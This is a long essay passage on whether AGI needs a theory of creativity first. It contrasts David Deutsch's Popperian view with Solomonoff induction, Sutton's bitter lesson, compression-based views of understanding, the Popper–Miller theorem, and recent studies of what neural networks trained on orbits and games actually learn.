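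Knowing that a program exists doesn't help much with finding it. A 125-kilobyte file holds a million bits, which can be set in 2^1,000,000 ways, a number with more than 300,000 digits. If Deutsch is right, one of the possible programs of some length is a person, but nobody will find it by trying them all.

### What apes and cats can't do

In Deutsch's view, people could create explanations long before they made much visible progress. The ancestors of modern humans made clothes and campfires, and each generation learned how from the last. A child who watches an adult cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what each action is for and correct the guess. Deutsch says Bayesian updating is inadequate for this because it doesn't produce new guesses.

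Apes learn from each other too, but Deutsch cites Richard Byrne's research on gorillas, which pick up useful behaviours without understanding what they are for. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the harder case of a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps on a door handle to open the door, although it has never seen anyone open a door that way. This looks much like a conjecture followed by a test. Deutsch replied that animals' genes contain very sophisticated programs for coping with new surroundings, and that a program for jumping onto branches could well work on door handles.

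That answer is a little too convenient, because one could say the same about nearly any clever thing an animal does. Deutsch himself dislikes explanations that are this easy to vary. He did make a more definite claim about dogs. He said that a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself until it gets free, because it has no idea of making matters worse for a moment in order to get out. If a dog did back further into the bush to find another way out, that would count against his claim.

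### A program with no list of right answers

Someone who orders a program to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit can specify that 0 must give 32 and 100 must give 212, then check the results. In the full version of *Creative Blocks*, Deutsch imagines ordering a program that explains dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity seems to hold galaxies together. The customer can't list the acceptable explanations, because she would have to think of them herself, and then the program's answer would not be new.

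But people can often recognise an answer they could not have produced. Someone who has lost the key to a padlock may have no idea what shape it was, and can still tell in a second whether another key fits. Readers made much the same objection online soon after the essay appeared. One proposed a program that generates random hypotheses, works out what they imply, discards those that conflict with the data and suggests experiments to test the rest. Such a program would be very slow, but not impossible. Another reader replied that this was like proposing a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves.

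Several of these readers thought Deutsch should have discussed Solomonoff induction, a mathematical recipe from the 1960s that comes close to being a general theory of guessing. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis and keeps those whose output matches the data so far. Each one gets a weight of

2⁻ᴸ

where L is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than its rival gets about a thousandth of the weight. Any explanation that a computer can express is in there somewhere. Unfortunately no computer can carry out the full recipe, and versions with a time limit have to leave out most of the programs. Nor does matching the data make something a good explanation. Deutsch would point out that "Demeter did it" is short and matches a great deal.

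One reader said that creativity is just search, and another objected that this explains no more than saying dark matter is just physics. Deutsch and the readers mostly agreed that the hard part is finding good guesses in a reasonable time. Deutsch calls this a philosophical problem, while some readers called it an engineering problem. The difference matters because engineers can usually tell whether they are getting closer to their goal, and Deutsch thinks that nobody working on AGI can.

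Deutsch uses chess as an example. He says every improvement in chess programs since Turing designed one in 1948 has come from restricting the program more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide halfway through a game to play the most interesting move instead of the best one. It could also invent a new game or refuse to play. A chess program can't consider any of these options, and Deutsch thinks that is why it plays so well. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises a talk in which Deutsch called AI the opposite of AGI.

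Deutsch thinks programmers will have to give up "defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it". He doesn't think the Turing test solves this problem, because it needs a judge who can already think. People could judge over the internet, but then the program would be learning to keep them unsure, and he sees no reason to believe that a program that keeps a judge unsure for longer is closer to being a person. He made a similar complaint about a test that Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

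A blog post titled *Aeon Magazine* (2014) quotes Deutsch's best-known comparison from the full essay. He compared people who hope to build an AGI before they understand how one would work to people who think a skyscraper will take off once it has enough floors. But we have a theory of flight, which is how we know that skyscrapers won't fly. Deutsch himself says that nobody has a theory of creativity, so it is hard to see how he can be equally sure about what larger programs will never do. Ruth might answer that someone who had only ever seen water get warmer would not expect it to boil.

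### The difference between people and chimpanzees

Near the end of *Creative Blocks*, Deutsch sounds surprisingly hopeful. He argues that because people can create explanations and apes can't, the information needed to do this must lie in the relatively tiny number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore finds it plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough", though it will have to be one of the best ideas ever.

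Humans and chimpanzees differ at roughly 35 million single letters of DNA out of about three billion, and most of those differences probably do very little. But early readers noticed a gap in Deutsch's inference. If general intelligence needs four things and chimpanzees already have three, the genetic difference contains only the fourth. Adding it would be enough to give a chimpanzee general intelligence. A programmer, however, starts with nothing and needs all four, and in 2012 nobody could write a program with a chimpanzee's abilities either. Readers also pointed out that genes act within a mother's body and then within a culture, which may supply some of what a person needs.

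Deutsch could reply that A, B and C are things like sight and balance, which a program might not need, since people who can't see or walk still create explanations. He told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons should be able to give it a fully human intellect, which suggests he thinks the ape's brain lacks only the right program. Even if that is so, the program could still depend on much that the ape's brain already does, such as remembering things and noticing which of them are alike.

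Even if a single idea is all that's missing, that doesn't tell us when AGI will arrive, because a short message can be very hard to guess. If a password is only 100 random bits long, a computer trying a billion passwords a second would still need about 40 trillion years to try every possibility. An idea isn't a random password, and someone might have the missing one next week or in three centuries. Deutsch has separate reasons for thinking that nobody can predict discoveries of this kind. In his Cambridge talk, he said there was no sign that AGI was imminent, but if one idea could be enough, it isn't obvious what a sign would look like. So Tomas is right not to give Ruth a date, but he also can't tell her that AGI is far away.

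### Evolution had no theory

The building claim has an obvious counterexample. Evolution produced minds that create explanations, and it did so without a theory of anything.

Deutsch knows this, and calls the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought beginning anywhere in the universe. In 2019 he asked whether programmers could repeat it by letting a population of ape-like AIs evolve in a virtual world. He answered that if the experiment succeeded, it would be the most immoral in history, because nobody knows how to get that result without causing vast suffering. Patel asked why the experimenters couldn't stop the simulation when the first general intelligence appeared. Deutsch said that moment would not be clear. He thinks the first creatures with real creativity used all of it to copy their elders' customs, so their simulated counterparts would already be suffering before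 anyone watching could tell them apart from the rest.

This is a reason not to run the experiment, but it doesn't make the experiment any more likely to fail. If the experiment might succeed, Deutsch's supporters usually state the building claim too strongly.

Deutsch gives a more technical reply in the full version of the 2012 essay. Programmers who use evolutionary algorithms make many slightly different copies of a program, keep the ones that score best and repeat. If the programs are scored on how well they pass as a person, the judge needs the ability the programmers are trying to create. The early readers answered that natural evolution had no such judge. Creatures that left more descendants became more common, and thinking appeared along the way. A programmer could reward something easier to measure and hope that thinking appears too.

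Deutsch's own account of how the mind evolved seems to count against his claim that a fixed criterion can't lead to AGI. He argues that the benefits of innovation can't have driven the evolution of the human brain, because for hundreds of thousands of years there was almost no innovation. Instead, he says, the benefit came from preserving cultural knowledge, which required copying it faithfully. If he's right, creativity evolved under pressure to copy, which is nearly the opposite of creating.

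A Popperian can still say that evolution is a kind of conjecture and criticism, in which mutations are the guesses and the environment eliminates the errors. This preserves the idea that all knowledge grows that way. But evolution worked without anyone understanding it, and if blind mutation counts as conjecture, the Popperian needs to explain why adjusting a neural network and keeping the changes that reduce its errors doesn't count too.

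Deutsch's remaining case is mostly practical. Evolution took billions of years across a whole planet, and as far as we know it produced explainers only once. Nobody knows which features of the environment mattered, so a programmer would not know which ones to simulate. That is a good reason to doubt that simulated evolution will produce AGI soon, but it doesn't apply to every way of building a mind without a theory of knowledge.

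### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Perhaps engineers can build AGI without a theory of knowledge, as they built steam engines without a theory of thermodynamics. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the first real theory of how much work an engine can get from heat until 1824, and physicists settled the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. By then steam engines had been driving mills for decades, and people had developed the theory partly to understand them.

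But Newcomen did have some theory. People already knew that air has weight and that steam leaves a partial vacuum when it condenses, and he used this to make the atmosphere push down a piston. A Popperian would say that he had a shallow explanation of his engine, and that nobody has even that for how people come up with ideas. Newcomen's successors could also measure their progress by how much water an engine raised for each bushel of coal. If a new valve helped the engine raise a little more, they kept it.

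A combination lock with ten dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has ten billion combinations. If it gives no sign until all ten dials are right, a thief may have to try every combination. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, he needs at most a hundred turns and doesn't have to know how locks work. Newcomen's successors had a similar advantage, because they could tell when a change improved the steam engine. Deutsch thinks people trying to create an AGI get no such signs of progress. He agrees with Turing that we will know an AGI when we see one, but he says this won't help anyone to create it, and he doesn't think a better chess program or chatbot is a step towards one.

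Much of the disagreement between Ruth and Tomas is about whether the rises on her chart show progress toward AGI. She thinks each one does, and he thinks they show progress toward something else. The history of steam can't settle which of them is right, but it does show that builders can do without a correct theory when they have a rough one and a way to notice improvement. Deutsch's argument therefore depends heavily on his claim that nothing short of AGI counts as an improvement. That claim depends on his view that an animal or a program either has the ability to explain or lacks it entirely.

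### The bitter lesson

Engineers choose a neural network's general layout, its training examples and a way of scoring its answers. An automatic procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until the scores improve. The resulting network may do something that nobody knows how to program directly, such as recognise cats.

The computer scientist Rich Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have eventually outperformed the alternatives by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He says researchers tend to build what they know about a subject into their systems. This is satisfying and helps for a while, but then progress levels off, and somebody overtakes them with a simpler method and a lot more computing power.

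He gives several examples. In the 1970s the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Computer vision programs used to look for edges and simple shapes such as cylinders, but researchers have since replaced nearly all of these methods with neural networks that have very little built in. In go, programs that used large amounts of search and learned by playing against themselves replaced programs that relied on human knowledge of the game.

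If Sutton is right, people who insist on understanding the mind first are likely to lose again, but he and Deutsch still share some ground. Sutton advises building in only the methods that can make discoveries, not the discoveries themselves, since "we want AI agents that can discover like we can". Deutsch similarly says that adding predetermined functions to a program will never make it general. He also describes the search for understanding, in terms Sutton could have used, as a search through a space of ideas too large to go through exhaustively.

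Deutsch and Sutton disagree about whether anybody already has the methods. Sutton names search and learning, the two that seem to him to scale without limit. A Popperian can reply that every success on his list had a fixed objective that a machine could check, such as winning a game or getting a word right. Seventy years of such successes might be weak evidence about a task whose objective nobody can write down. Tomas would add that Sutton is arguing from past cases to a future one. This is a bit unfair, because Sutton explains the pattern by the falling price of computation and says that the contents of minds are too complex for people to write in by hand.

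I would not expect the bitter lesson to persuade anyone who accepts Deutsch's premises about explanation.

People have built machines that handle speech, vision and go without first understanding how people do these things, so such understanding is not always necessary. Explanation could be an exception, but the case for treating it as one rests on what Deutsch says about fixed objectives.

### Does a fixed objective limit the result?

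Engineers train a language model, in the first stage at least, by adjusting its parameters θ to make this number as small as they can:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | the words before it; θ)

Here wᵢ is a word in the training text, N is the number of words, and p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A word the model gave a probability of 50% adds about 0.69 to the sum, while one it gave 1% adds about 4.6. This objective is fixed and easy to test.

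But the formula only scores the model's guesses. It doesn't specify how the model should make them, or how to handle a question unlike anything in the text. Deutsch may be right that no list of correct outputs could define an AGI, but a process with a fixed score might still produce one. Natural selection scores creatures by their descendants, and it produced people who become monks or spend their lives on number theory.

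The chess example obscures this difference. A chess program can't propose a new game partly because its only possible outputs are chess moves. A language model can produce any text, including a refusal to play or the rules of a new game. A Popperian would answer that writing "I'd rather not play" is not the same as deciding not to, and that the model's training text contains many such statements. That's a reasonable doubt about a particular model, but resolving it would require examining what the model does.

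Patel raised a similar point using AlphaZero, which began as an almost blank neural network. He asked whether a network like that, trained on financial history, might work out profitable trades by itself. Deutsch said that this was possible in chess but not in the economy, where most value comes from new knowledge. He thought no program short of an AGI could have had the idea of the smartphone when most people expected it to fail. If a machine did make a fortune from complicated trades, he gave the credit to the person who had the idea of how to search for them. That argument is convincing if the programmer really had the idea, but less so if she supplied only data and a score and can't explain the trades herself.

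Deutsch's better reply is that people can change their objectives. They may set out to solve one problem, decide that another is more interesting, and then revise their standards for a good answer. He thinks these objectives are ideas open to criticism, whereas engineers choose the score for a neural network and the network can't criticize it. Training may also remove an odd idea that lowers the score now but would have been useful later. These limits are real but a matter of degree, and they probably matter more when the score rewards conformity. Once training stops, the score no longer affects what the system does.

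Deutsch suggests that another mark of an AGI is that nobody can prove, from its initial state and without running it, what it will never think. This doesn't help much in telling AGI from other programs, because programs that nobody would call minds can be unpredictable in the same way. This follows from Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

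### Are all minds equal?

Many people who expect AGI also expect superintelligence, a machine as far beyond people as people are beyond insects. Deutsch thinks computational universality rules this out. He argues that all thinking is computation and a universal computer can emulate any other, so human brains can think anything an AGI can. The only differences are in speed and memory, and people can use the same technology to add more of both to their own brains. He told Patel that even if love or mathematical insight needed a special part of the brain, an artificial device could replace it by sending the same signals.

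*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* describes the resulting view that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can. Deutsch argues that facts beyond all human understanding would be like the supernatural, and would also affect the things we do understand, so our explanations of everything else would fail too. That seems too quick, because people predicted eclipses well, and understood something about them, long before they knew what gravity was.

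Running a program is also different from understanding it. A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out every step of a program that designs aircraft and learn nothing about aircraft. So the fact that a brain can emulate any computer doesn't by itself show that a person can grasp any idea. Deutsch needs a further premise about explanation, and some of his early readers noticed that it would be difficult to check, because no human could give an example of an idea that no human could have.

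*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) makes a more practical objection. Computers that are universal in theory are not equally capable, because real ones have limited memory and speed. The person with the pencil, doing one step a second, would take about 32 years to match one second of a machine that does a billion. Both can compute the same things, but the person would be too slow to help in an emergency. An AGI that thought 365 times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking every day. If people took ten years to develop a way of speeding up their own brains, it would have done 3,650 years of thinking by then.

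Deutsch replies that people have used technology to help them think since they invented writing, and will go on doing so. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. Unlike a brain, a program can move to a faster computer as soon as one is available. Deutsch himself says in *Creative Blocks* that someone could copy an AGI into many computers at the touch of a button. In 2019 he added that the AGI would have to share its hardware and other possessions with the copies. That would slow the copying, though perhaps not by much if hardware were cheap.

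Patel also pressed Deutsch on the differences between people. More than a fifth of American adults, Patel said, score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and can't find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch thought that so large a group could not have defective brains, and that they lacked the right ideas and the wish to acquire them. When Patel brought up identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores have a correlation of about 0.8, Deutsch suggested that adults might treat both twins alike because of some trait that nobody had measured. He didn't know what the trait was, and almost any trait would have fit his explanation.

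Even if Deutsch is right, his view is less reassuring than it sounds. In *Creative Blocks* he says that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people, and could do enormous harm. On his theory, that person has the same kind of mind as everyone else and differs mainly in their ideas. An AGI with equally good ideas could copy itself, ideas included, in the time it takes to copy a file.

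## Can a system that learns from data arrive at explanations?

Deutsch says nobody knows how people produce new guesses. Some computer scientists think they have had the answer, in principle, since the 1960s, and that the remaining problem is to approximate it with a practical amount of computation. If they are right, Ruth has a theory of learning, as well as a pattern on a chart, and the theory explains why more data and computing power should bring more understanding.

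### Every program at once

The theory starts from Solomonoff induction, the recipe that keeps every program whose output fits the data and gives the shorter ones more weight. Ray Solomonoff designed it to predict how any sequence of digits will continue. If L(p) is the length of program p in bits, the total weight of a sequence x is

M(x) = Σ 2⁻ᴸ⁽ᵖ⁾, summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

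and the probability that the next digit is 0 is M(x0) / M(x), where x0 is the same sequence with a 0 added. The programs use a code in which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, which stops the weights from adding up to more than 1.

Suppose the digits so far are 0101010101. A program that prints 01 over and over might take 20 bits. Another, which prints 01 five times and then only 1s, might take 30, because it has to specify when to switch. Both fit the data, but the first has 1,024 times the weight, so the method assigns a high probability to 0 as the next digit. Similarly, the theory that bread will turn poisonous at the end of next year gets less weight than the ordinary theory because specifying the date takes extra bits.

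In 1978 Solomonoff proved that this works well if a computable process, possibly with randomness in it, generates the digits. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for that process. The expected sum of the squared errors in the method's probabilities, over the whole endless sequence, is at most about 0.35 K. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the expected total is at most about 350, so the errors eventually shrink almost to nothing.

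This answers one of Deutsch's complaints, that Bayesian updating doesn't produce new hypotheses. The complaint is true of Ruth, who had only two on her list, but Solomonoff's list already contains everything a computer can express, including Newton's theory, Einstein's, and whatever replaces them. If Deutsch is right that a computer can imitate any physical object, then the list also contains a correct account of every physical object, so nobody has to add new hypotheses.

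Finding the right theory on the list is harder. To work out the weight of a sequence, we have to know which programs print it, and some programs run for a long time without printing anything. Turing's proof about stopping implies that no general method can tell whether such a program will eventually print the right digits or run forever. A computer can run all the programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and its estimate of the weight will rise toward the true value, but we can never know how far below that value the estimate still is. Keeping to short programs doesn't help much, since there are as many strings of just 100 bits as there were passwords in the earlier example.

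A real machine needs some way to find the good programs early, which is more or less what Deutsch means by creativity. Solomonoff defined the right answer but gave no practical way to find it. Still, someone who accepts his definition only needs a good enough shortcut through a known space of programs, not an unknown kind of process, and shortcuts can improve gradually.

The weights need defending as well. Suppose two hypotheses h₁ and h₂ both imply the evidence x. As Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, point out, Bayes' theorem then gives

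P(h₁ | x) / P(h₂ | x) = P(h₁) / P(h₂)

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, the evidence may raise the probability of both, but it can't change which is more probable. Popper called this "shattering". For example, he thought the evidence available in 1917 fitted Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity equally well, so any Bayesian preference between them came from the prior.

In Solomonoff's method, likewise, the preference for short programs comes entirely from the prior. A program's length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the poisonous-bread theory is shorter. Switching languages changes the lengths by no more than a fixed number of bits, so the choice matters less as data accumulate, but it can still affect conclusions drawn from only a few observations. A Popperian may still find the method familiar, because it admits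 every conjecture and uses observations only to remove them.

### A number for intelligence

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from predicting to acting. He and Shane Legg then used it to define intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They take intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵐ⁾ V(m, π), summed over every computable environment m

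Here π is the agent, V(m, π) is its expected reward in environment m, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(m) is the length of the shortest program that simulates m. A chess program does well in the few environments that amount to chess and badly almost everywhere else, so its score is low. An agent that can learn whatever game it is given scores much higher.

On this definition, machines can have more or less general intelligence, and it makes sense to ask how fast it is rising. Deutsch holds that a program either can create explanations or can't. His objection to fixed objectives also applies to this definition, because the reward comes from outside the agent.

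Nobody can calculate the score exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as "only asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. The weights are controversial here too. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, saying that people generally consider it rational to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal. Elton mentions a stronger objection from the AI researcher François Chollet, who thinks the razor works against extrapolation because the simplest model of the data so far may leave out what it would need in a new situation.

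### Is understanding a kind of compression?

People often simplify the theory to the claim that predicting or compressing something well means understanding it. Predicting and compressing are nearly the same task. If a model gives the next word a probability p, a program using the model can store that word in about −log₂ p bits, so likely words take up less space than unlikely ones. Engineers train a language model by minimising the average of these lengths, measured in different units, so they are also building a text compressor.

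Kepler replaced Tycho Brahe's long tables of planetary positions with a few ellipses. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) imagines an inventor presenting Emperor Rudolf II with a mechanical neural network for the same job. One version fits a separate curve, made of many short straight pieces, to each planet's path across the sky. Another represents the planets as moving round the sun and derives their positions in the sky from that. Both might match Brahe's tables, but the second needs far fewer numbers and explains why Mars sometimes seems to move backwards. The second version has some of Kepler's assumptions built in, though.

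Deutsch's objection that "Demeter did it" is short can also be answered. In Solomonoff's scheme, a program has to reproduce the data in detail, and Demeter's sadness alone doesn't specify any dates. The program would also need a table of when winter comes in each place, and with that table it would be shorter without Demeter. A program that uses the tilt of the Earth's axis can calculate the seasons and the length of the day at any latitude from a few numbers. Good compression therefore removes the kind of detail that Deutsch calls easy to vary, at least if the data are varied enough.

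If the data come from one narrow area, a short description of them may be useless outside it. Elton recalls a program he worked on that learned to predict molecular properties from examples of explosives and propellants. It predicted that a sugar molecule would have a high explosive energy.

Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), tried to build the theory directly, without neural networks. Their program, AlexNot, attempts ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and every puzzle has a different rule. AlexNot varies and combines small programs, keeps those that compress the examples best, and applies the result to a new grid. It solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles, using about 30 seconds of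 an ordinary processor's time on each.

That is a low score by the standards of 2026, but AlexNot found its rules without being given them. Case and Danger had supplied the parts, which were pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as movement and counting. A Popperian could say the creative work lay in choosing those parts. But people also seem to start life with some such ideas, and nobody thinks this stops their later inventions from counting as creative.

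### The Popper–Miller theorem

Deutsch has a more technical objection to Bayesian theories of learning, taken from Popper and Miller's *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* (1983). The algebra is fairly short, but Deutsch told Walker that he and a colleague had spent several years trying to write a more understandable version of the proof.

The support that evidence e gives a hypothesis h is the change in its probability:

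s(h | e) = p(h | e) − p(h)

Any hypothesis h is equivalent to two statements taken together, "h or e" and "h or not-e". If both are true, h must be true, because e and not-e can't both be. At least one of the two statements is always true, so their probabilities add up to 1 + p(h). After the evidence they add up to 1 + p(h | e). The changes therefore add up as well:

s(h | e) = s(h or e | e) + s(h or not-e | e)

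Once we know e, "h or e" is certain, so its probability has risen by 1 − p(h or e). The other statement is false only when e is true and h is not, so its probability starts at 1 − p(e)(1 − p(h | e)). It ends at p(h | e), because e has ruled out not-e. Subtracting the first from the second gives

s(h or not-e | e) = −(1 − p(h | e))(1 − p(e))

Neither bracket can be negative, so this change is never positive.

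Suppose Ruth has ten AI systems that she can't tell apart. Two have learned a general method that always solves a certain kind of problem. Given a new problem of that kind, those two solve it, three others solve it by luck, and five fail. If Ruth picks a system at random, the probability p(h) that it has the method is 0.2, and the probability p(e) that it solves the problem is 0.5.

Now suppose the system she picked solves the problem. Two of the five successful systems have the method, so p(h | e) is 0.4 and the total support is +0.2. The probability of "it has the method or it solves the problem" rises from 0.5 to 1, a change of +0.5. The probability of "it has the method or it fails" falls from 0.7 to 0.4, a change of −0.3, because that statement is true of seven systems in ten but only two of the five successful ones.

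Popper and Miller pointed out that, for a hypothesis h and evidence e, "h or e" follows from e by ordinary deduction. They regarded "h or not-e" as the part of h that goes beyond the evidence, and the evidence always counts against that part. They concluded that all probabilistic support is deductive, and called this result "completely devastating" to the idea that probability theory can describe induction.

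Critics mostly accept the algebra but deny that "h or not-e" is the part of h that goes beyond e. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* explains that most of what a hypothesis implies follows from neither part alone, only from the two together. For instance, if Ruth's system has the method, it will solve the next new problem. That prediction goes beyond the first success, but it doesn't follow from "it has the method or it failed the first problem", so Popper and Miller's account of what goes beyond the evidence leaves it out.

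Predictions like this can become more probable. Suppose one of the three lucky systems would also solve the second problem, as would one of the five that failed the first. Then four of the ten systems would solve the second problem, including three of the five that solved the first. After seeing a system solve the first problem, Ruth should raise her probability that it will solve the second from 40% to 60%, and the theorem gives no reason against doing so.

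Popper and Miller knew of such counterexamples and accepted the facts. They replied that nobody had shown evidence positively supporting a hypothesis without some deductive connection between the two, and they challenged believers in induction to give a better definition of the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. Intellectual Mathematics calls this a diversion, since nobody had disputed the point about deductive connections, and challenging others to find a better definition does not defend their own.

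Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, argued that even the support for "h or e" isn't purely deductive. He gave two examples with the same logical relations. The probability of "h or not-e" falls by 0.2 in both, but the probability of h rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in one and falls from 0.7 to 0.6 in the other. Logic can't account for this difference, which comes from the probabilities people had at the start.

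The theorem is true of any consistent set of probabilities, including those of a machine that learns from data and predicts extremely well, so it can't show that such a machine is impossible. At most it bears on whether to call what the machine does induction. Deutsch has a better argument when he asks where the hypotheses come from, but the theorem is irrelevant to that question.

### Kepler's data without Newton's law

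Researchers can also test the rival theory by training a network to predict something and examining what it has learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler would arrive at Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, wrote out the positions as sequences, and trained a transformer to predict the next position. The transformer, the type of network behind most language models, had 109 million parameters. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet would stay where it was.

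To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues gave it small new tasks and looked at how it filled in the gaps. If it had worked out Newtonian mechanics, it should need only a few examples to learn the force on a planet, which follows from the masses and the distance:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

They trained it further on the true forces at 1% of the positions in our own solar system, and its estimates for the other positions were poor. They then repeated this with thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's answers. For one sample of systems it found F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). Four other samples produced four different formulas, also nonsense. When they gave a very simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

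The test was perhaps a little harsh, because a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass and the network therefore had almost no way to learn that mass from the orbits. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by supplying two true forces from each system in the larger test. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the formula was still wrong.

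They found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Networks trained on the moves from millions of games nearly always chose legal moves. But when the researchers further trained one of them to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces but still got the set of legal moves exactly right. It had learned little beyond what it needed to predict the next move. Tomas would expect this of a system trained only to predict.

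### Networks that found a compact rule

The best-known example on the other side is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). It had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. The network was trained on the answers to 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised those and got the others wrong. Long after it had stopped making mistakes on the training pairs, it began to get the others right too.

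The researchers found that it had come to treat each number as an angle and to combine the angles using a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The network failed when they removed the parts that did this, and did no worse when they removed the rest. Nobody had programmed the rule in, but the training procedure penalised large parameters, and a table of memorised answers needs larger ones than the general method does. This makes it a clear case of compression leading to a general rule. It is also a very small case, because the network can add on only one clock and nobody can test how far its rule applies beyond that.

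Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, revisited the orbits and traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and every bin had its own arbitrary code, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Even after training, its internal map of space was imprecise. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added some noise during training so that the network would learn to recover from its own errors. They then varied how many past positions it received, and measured how accurately they could read the shape of the ellipse and the force from its internal activity.

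| Past positions the network could see | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With a long view the network fitted ellipses, like Kepler, and with a short one it calculated forces, like Newton. We can see why from a standard approximation:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

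The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. With only two positions to go on, the only thing left to work out is the acceleration, which depends on the force. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law has this form. Someone who didn't know the law would have had no particular reason to choose two.

The network with the longer input also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. An engineer who kept the network with the lower error would have discarded the Newtonian one. This supports Deutsch's worry about fixed objectives, although it also shows that the same kind of network can learn either theory, depending on what input its designers give it.

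Finding a quantity inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, propose ways to test whether it does and illustrate them on a network trained on body movements and radar signals. They check whether this network relies on the Doppler law, which links the signal's frequency to speed, even though the training data contain neither quantity.

The results of *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks* (2026) are just as mixed. Networks trained to predict a spring, a pendulum and a more complicated system developed internal quantities that stay almost constant along each path, as energy does. The researchers could calculate the energy from these quantities fairly simply, with an R² above 0.944. But the method works only for systems that obey a certain form of mechanics, and only if the network receives matching pairs of positions and momenta, so people had again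 supplied a good deal of theory.

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) describes tests of planetary models under changed conditions. Some performed well on heavier or more elongated systems. But in one test with four planets, all four models did worse on average than a guess that no planet would move.

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three well-known kinds of system that learn an internal model of how their surroundings respond to their actions. They deliberately chose easy tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Some systems scored well even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. For one system, the researchers removed the parts that estimate rewards and choose actions, and made it plan with its internal model alone. Versions with accurate models did as well as before, but those that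 had learned to control the pole or a pendulum from images did much worse, because the missing parts had been making up for a bad model. For Ruth, this is a warning that a high score on a task doesn't show that a system understands it.

### Guessing a cause and building a wind tunnel

Some critics think these networks lack a whole type of reasoning. Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, argues in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), reviewed in The Critic's *The limits of logic* (2022), that the missing type is abduction. Abduction is guessing at an explanation, such as seeing a wet street and concluding that it must have rained. Larson says that AI has only ever imitated deduction and induction, that nobody "has the slightest clue" how to program abduction, and that no one is working on it.

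The last part was wrong, partly because of terminology. Case and Danger note that computer scientists often use "induction" for finding the theory that best fits the data, which philosophers call abduction. Researchers had been working on that since Solomonoff. Larson's examples are also out of date. He used "the box is in the pen" to show that machines can't handle double meanings, but current language models interpret it easily. A defender of Larson could say that the models have only seen enough similar sentences, but then it isn't clear what a machine would have to do to show abduction. A test in which the right guess was not in the training data would help.

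Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, make a stronger case using the example of heavier-than-air flight. In 1900 the records consisted largely of failed machines and some dead pilots, and several eminent scientists doubted that people would ever fly. A system that predicted from those records would probably have predicted failure too. Felin and Holweg use the term "data–belief asymmetry" for situations in which someone believes something the existing data don't support. In their view, people can act on such a belief because they have a causal theory, which they use to choose experiments that produce new data.

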